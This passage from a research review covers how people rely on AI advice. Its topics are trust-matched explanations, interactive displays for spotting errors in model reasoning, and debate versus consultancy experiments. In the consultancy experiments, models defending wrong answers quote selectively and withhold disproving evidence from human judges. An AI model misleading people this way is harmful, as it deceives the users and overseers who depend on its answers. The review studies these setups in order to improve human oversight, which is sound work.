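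People with university degrees answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose between possible diagnoses. For each of thirty problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In the main version, the AI's stated confidence matched its real chance of being right, and it was right 71% of the time. Another version, used only for the science questions, overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time.

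In a preliminary experiment, doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted their reliance on it in the next problem. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to write two kinds of explanation:

- Supporting explanation: three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer, which the assistant showed when trust was below 5.
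- Counter-explanation: one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, which the assistant showed when trust was above 8.

They tested each kind separately, with 30 people per group for the science questions and 20 doctors per group for the diagnoses. One comparison group saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and another saw the explanation on every problem.

When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%, compared with no explanation. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Each range covers the two tasks and both versions of the AI.

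A warning might make people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, so Srinivasan and Thomason also added together the rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Counter-explanations lowered this total as well, which means that any increase in the rejection of right advice was smaller than the fall in over-reliance.

Showing these explanations on every problem worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. With the overconfident AI, participants who always saw counter-explanations did worse when their trust was high than those who saw none. The researchers suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when they appear on every problem.

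These comparisons may have been between different kinds of people. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the assistant's behaviour on earlier problems could affect who later had high or low trust. This problem does not arise in the results for all disagreements between users and the AI, where the benefits of counter-explanations were smaller but appeared in almost all comparisons.

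Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. Another experiment, using the science questions, tested delay alone. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. Extra time to consider the advice may therefore account for part of the benefit of explanations, at least for people who trust the AI too much.

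The pause was also much shorter than the discussion in the earlier admissions experiment, which reduced over-reliance too but took almost four minutes per decision. People can therefore become more careful without a conversation. The two experiments used different tasks, so we can't tell whether a pause works as well as a discussion.

### The same method with a real language model

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 2024. For each science question, the model produced ten lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The program used the most common answer as its advice and the share of the ten that gave it as its confidence. When the user's trust was low, the program showed a line of reasoning that supported the advice. When trust was high, it showed one that led to the other answer, if the model had produced one.

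Thirty people used this version, and another thirty saw only the advice and the confidence. The table covers cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Advice and confidence only | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
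| Sum of both error rates, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |

For questions with two options, the sum in the last row equals (1 − RAIR) + (1 − RSR), or 1 − discrimination, so discrimination rose from about 0.17 to 0.32. Unlike most of the chats in the loan experiment, this assistant seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, instead of only raising or lowering their agreement. However, the groups were small, and the comparison again depends on trust ratings that the assistant could affect.

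Participants could not question this assistant, so the experiment does not show whether a chat would add anything. The method may help because the program supplies opposing reasons when users are unlikely to look for them. In a chat that waits for questions, someone who trusts the advice has little reason to ask why it might be wrong. The steered chat in the loan experiment, which did not significantly improve reliance, also gave no reasons against its own advice.

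The method would also be difficult to use outside an experiment. It depends on users learning the correct answer after each problem, which rarely happens at work. It needs a measure of the user's trust in the assistant, and few people would rate their trust after every decision.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust from the history of each session, such as the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. None of the methods reliably detected high or low trust. Their F1 scores, which fall with missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for perfect detection, were 0.5 or less. An assistant that relied on these estimates would often show supporting reasons to people who already trusted it too much, or raise doubts with people who were already too sceptical.

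## Interactive displays for checking a language model's reasoning

Srinivasan and Thomason's program chose which line of a language model's reasoning to show. Researchers have also built displays that show all of the reasoning and make it easier to check, so that users can look for the faulty step themselves. These displays are interactive, because users can move through them at their own pace, but not conversational.

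### One maths problem in four formats

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested interactive displays with undergraduates at two American universities. They recruited 129 students and analysed responses from 125, excluding those who had answered unusually fast or slowly. Each student read ten solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had written to grade-school word problems. Nine of the ten contained a deliberate error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. Students marked each solution as correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, identified which of its four to seven steps was wrong.

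The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. The table shows a correct solution to a problem from the project page for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026), with the plain-text version filled in from the same steps. The problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles.

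| Format | How the solution appears |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Sentences, all visible at once: The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, which is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, which is 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet. |
| Stepwise text | One block at a time: Width = 10 tiles × 6 in = 60 inches. Then: Width = 60 in ÷ 12 = 5 feet. Then: Area = 5 ft × 10 ft = 50 sq ft. |
| Pseudo-code | Lines such as width_feet = width_inches / 12 and bathroom_area = width_feet × length_feet, beside a panel with the current value of each variable |
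| Graph | Boxes joined by arrows: "Width 60 in" leads through "÷12" to "Width 5 ft", "Length 120 in" leads through "÷12" to "Length 10 ft", and both lead through "×" to "Area 50 sq ft" |

The three interactive formats had forward and back buttons. They also placed the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers, and gave each variable its own colour throughout. The plain text had none of these features.

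| | Plain text | Stepwise text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |
| Neutral or positive about the side-by-side layout | not asked | 79% | 74% | 85% |
| Neutral or positive about the summary | not asked | 74% | 69% | 85% |
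| Neutral or positive about the colours | not asked | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| Neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time | not asked | 82% | 57% | 97% |

Students made significantly better judgements with each interactive format than with plain text, and were better at identifying the faulty step. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy. The effect size for the graph (r = 0.51) means that a randomly chosen graph user would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of plain text about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Students rated the graph highest for understanding, spotting errors and overall satisfaction. They found pseudo-code the most engaging, and stepwise text was the format they most wanted to study with.

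The differences in time were small compared with the variation within each group, and no two formats differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they print the same test statistic (13.12) for accuracy, location and time, which is probably a copying error.

### Did students find errors or just become suspicious?

Nine of the ten solutions were faulty, so a student who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Greater suspicion alone could therefore have raised the scores. But it would not have enabled students to identify which step was wrong, the task on which the interactive formats had their largest advantage.

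Graph users also accepted fewer faulty solutions. Readers of plain text judged 7.35 of ten solutions correctly on average. Nine of the ten were faulty, so these readers accepted between 1.65 and 2.65 faulty solutions, or 18% to 29%, depending on how they judged the correct one. The same calculation gives 5% to 16% for graph users. The ranges don't overlap, so over-reliance was lower with the graph either way.

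The experiment provides much less evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgements of correct solutions per format. Zhou and colleagues included only one so that they could cover all nine kinds of error without tiring the students. At work, where most of a model's solutions may be right, a display that made people reject correct ones could do more harm than this experiment would reveal.

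### Stepping, structure or better formatting?

The experiment tested the stepping buttons, colours, summary and layout together, so it can't show which of them helped. Only the buttons need an interactive display, since a printed page could have the same colours, summary and graph.

Some evidence suggests that revealing one step at a time was not essential. The pseudo-code format did not hide later steps this way, yet its users did about as well as those with stepwise text. The researchers recorded every click on the controls but do not report whether students who clicked more found more errors.

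Reformatting can also help without any interaction. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of DeepSeek R1's reasoning as easier to understand than the original text. Explanations written afterwards received similarly better ratings. A different group of participants rated each format in a separate study, and the ratings don't measure whether people could find mistakes.

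*ReTrace* (2025) compared interactive diagrams of a model's reasoning with the raw text. People with the diagrams wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and estimated more accurately how much of the reasoning the model used to check its own work. Some were surprised by how long the model kept re-evaluating a problem it had already solved. This comparison also changed visual structure and interactivity together, so it cannot separate their effects, and it measured understanding rather than error detection.

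To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would need to compare the interactive graph with a fixed picture of the same graph. Without that comparison, the maths experiment is stronger evidence for well-structured displays than for interactive ones. As in the physics experiments that used textbook passages, the size of the gain depends on how good the static version is.

### What a reader can check on the page

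If the bathroom solution had divided 60 inches by 10 instead of 12, anyone who knows that a foot has 12 inches could have found the mistake without outside information. Undergraduates could have solved most of these problems themselves, so the display only had to help them apply what they already knew to the right step.

A reader can also check such a solution without knowing how the model actually reached its answer. The written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, but if every step is valid and follows from the problem, the answer is still right.

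A loan officer can't check a forecast this way, because the applicant's file doesn't show whether they will repay. The forecast can be wrong even if every step of the explanation is accurate. Steering the bird classifier had the same limit.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe mathematically when a user's questions provide evidence. In their example, an organiser asks a language model whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The schedule must meet J requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and the organiser can check each one against fixed records. If there is a conflict, one requirement picked at random will reveal it with a probability of at least 1/J. Checking k different requirements therefore gives

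chance of finding a conflict ≥ k ÷ J.

With 20 requirements, ten checks would expose a single conflict half the time, if the organiser makes no mistakes. A question that only asks the model to clarify its answer doesn't count as evidence in this scheme, although it may help the organiser decide what to check next. The paper's guarantees hold only if someone can say how likely each check is to miss an error. Its experiments used language models instead of human checkers, so they don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

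Breaking a solution into steps makes each check smaller and so lowers the price of checking. It can't supply a check where none exists.

### Questioning one adviser or reading two

Some questions fall between these extremes because the evidence that would settle them exists but the user can't see it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Human judges answered a two-choice question about a story they had not read. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had the full text and argued for an answer.

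In debate, two copies of a language model defended opposite answers. In consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half of the time. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers had the model write sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that a language model acting as judge rated most convincing.

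Both arrangements had a static version, in which people read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which they could ask questions or comment between rounds. The static consultancy transcripts also contained questions, generated by GPT-4-Turbo. Every transcript had three rounds and a limit of 900 words, so people received similar amounts of text.

Twenty-one trained judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

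| What the judge received | Who could question the models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | Nobody | 60% |
| Static debate | Nobody | 88% |
| Interactive debate | The judge | 88% |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% (both consultancies combined) |
| Interactive consultancy | The judge | 78% (both consultancies combined) |

The judges' questions did not improve accuracy in debate, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions of consultancy either. Each version of debate had roughly 240 judgements, so the debate results are still compatible with a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction. The lack of improvement surprised Khan and colleagues, because judges can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

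Debate led to significantly better judgements than consultancy in both the static comparison (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Reading two opposing arguments therefore helped people more than being able to question one adviser.

The researchers read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong judgements. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. The consultant could quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid those that disproved it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was withholding it.

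In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce the missing passage. The most common problem in debates, found in 67% of mistakes, was that the model defending the right answer chose poor quotations. Khan and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments.

### Later experiments with human judges

Unlike the story experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people already had opinions. It asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued about the claims, citing reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

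People could ask questions in both arrangements, so the experiment can't show what the questions added. When a single consultant they could question contradicted their first answer, people who had been wrong switched to the right answer in 74.7% of sessions (RAIR 0.75), and people who had been right kept their answer in 49.3% (RSR 0.49). Their discrimination score was therefore 0.24, which means they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

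Debate helped people with mainstream views mainly by making them less likely to abandon right answers. They kept about 87% of their initially right answers after a debate and 64% after a consultancy. They corrected about the same share of their wrong answers in both (43% and 42%).

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no privileged text. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People answered, read a debate without questioning the debaters, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) with debate but did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

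The gain is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and guessing could produce a final accuracy of 57.6% in a group that size. The difference between the groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be due to chance. Judges in the story experiment, who could rely on verified quotations, did far better, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that the quotations were the cause.

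### When questions expose a mistake

The consultants in these experiments had to defend an answer even if it was wrong, which few real assistants are told to do. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people could question an ordinary assistant, GPT-3.5, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-choice questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly. The researchers suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking for particular facts first or asking separately whether each answer was true or false.

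People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after about seven minutes of work on each question. This was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answers. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

Recchia and colleagues then looked at the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer had been wrong, and read the 72 conversations in which the person still reached the right answer. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, the person's questions had drawn out a contradiction or pieces of information that together pointed to the right answer. The other 12 had various causes, including people clicking the wrong answer by accident. Questioning therefore exposed something useful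 in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

These results suggest that interaction helps when it leads users to evidence that can expose an error. Stepping through a maths solution can do this because users can check whether each step follows. Asking a consultant questions often fails to turn up such evidence because the consultant chooses what to show. No experiment has tested this directly by giving people the same chat or display for two sets of problems, one with errors they can check and one with errors they can't.

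Experiments with language models as judges provide some indirect support. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see the task and the proposed answer, and a critic model agreed or disagreed with the answer. The critic improved judgements in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after reading the critic's view. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

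People can also fail to find what they need even when they have access to good evidence. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them search the internet to verify the claims. Some also received the model's guidance on what to look up. After searching, both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.
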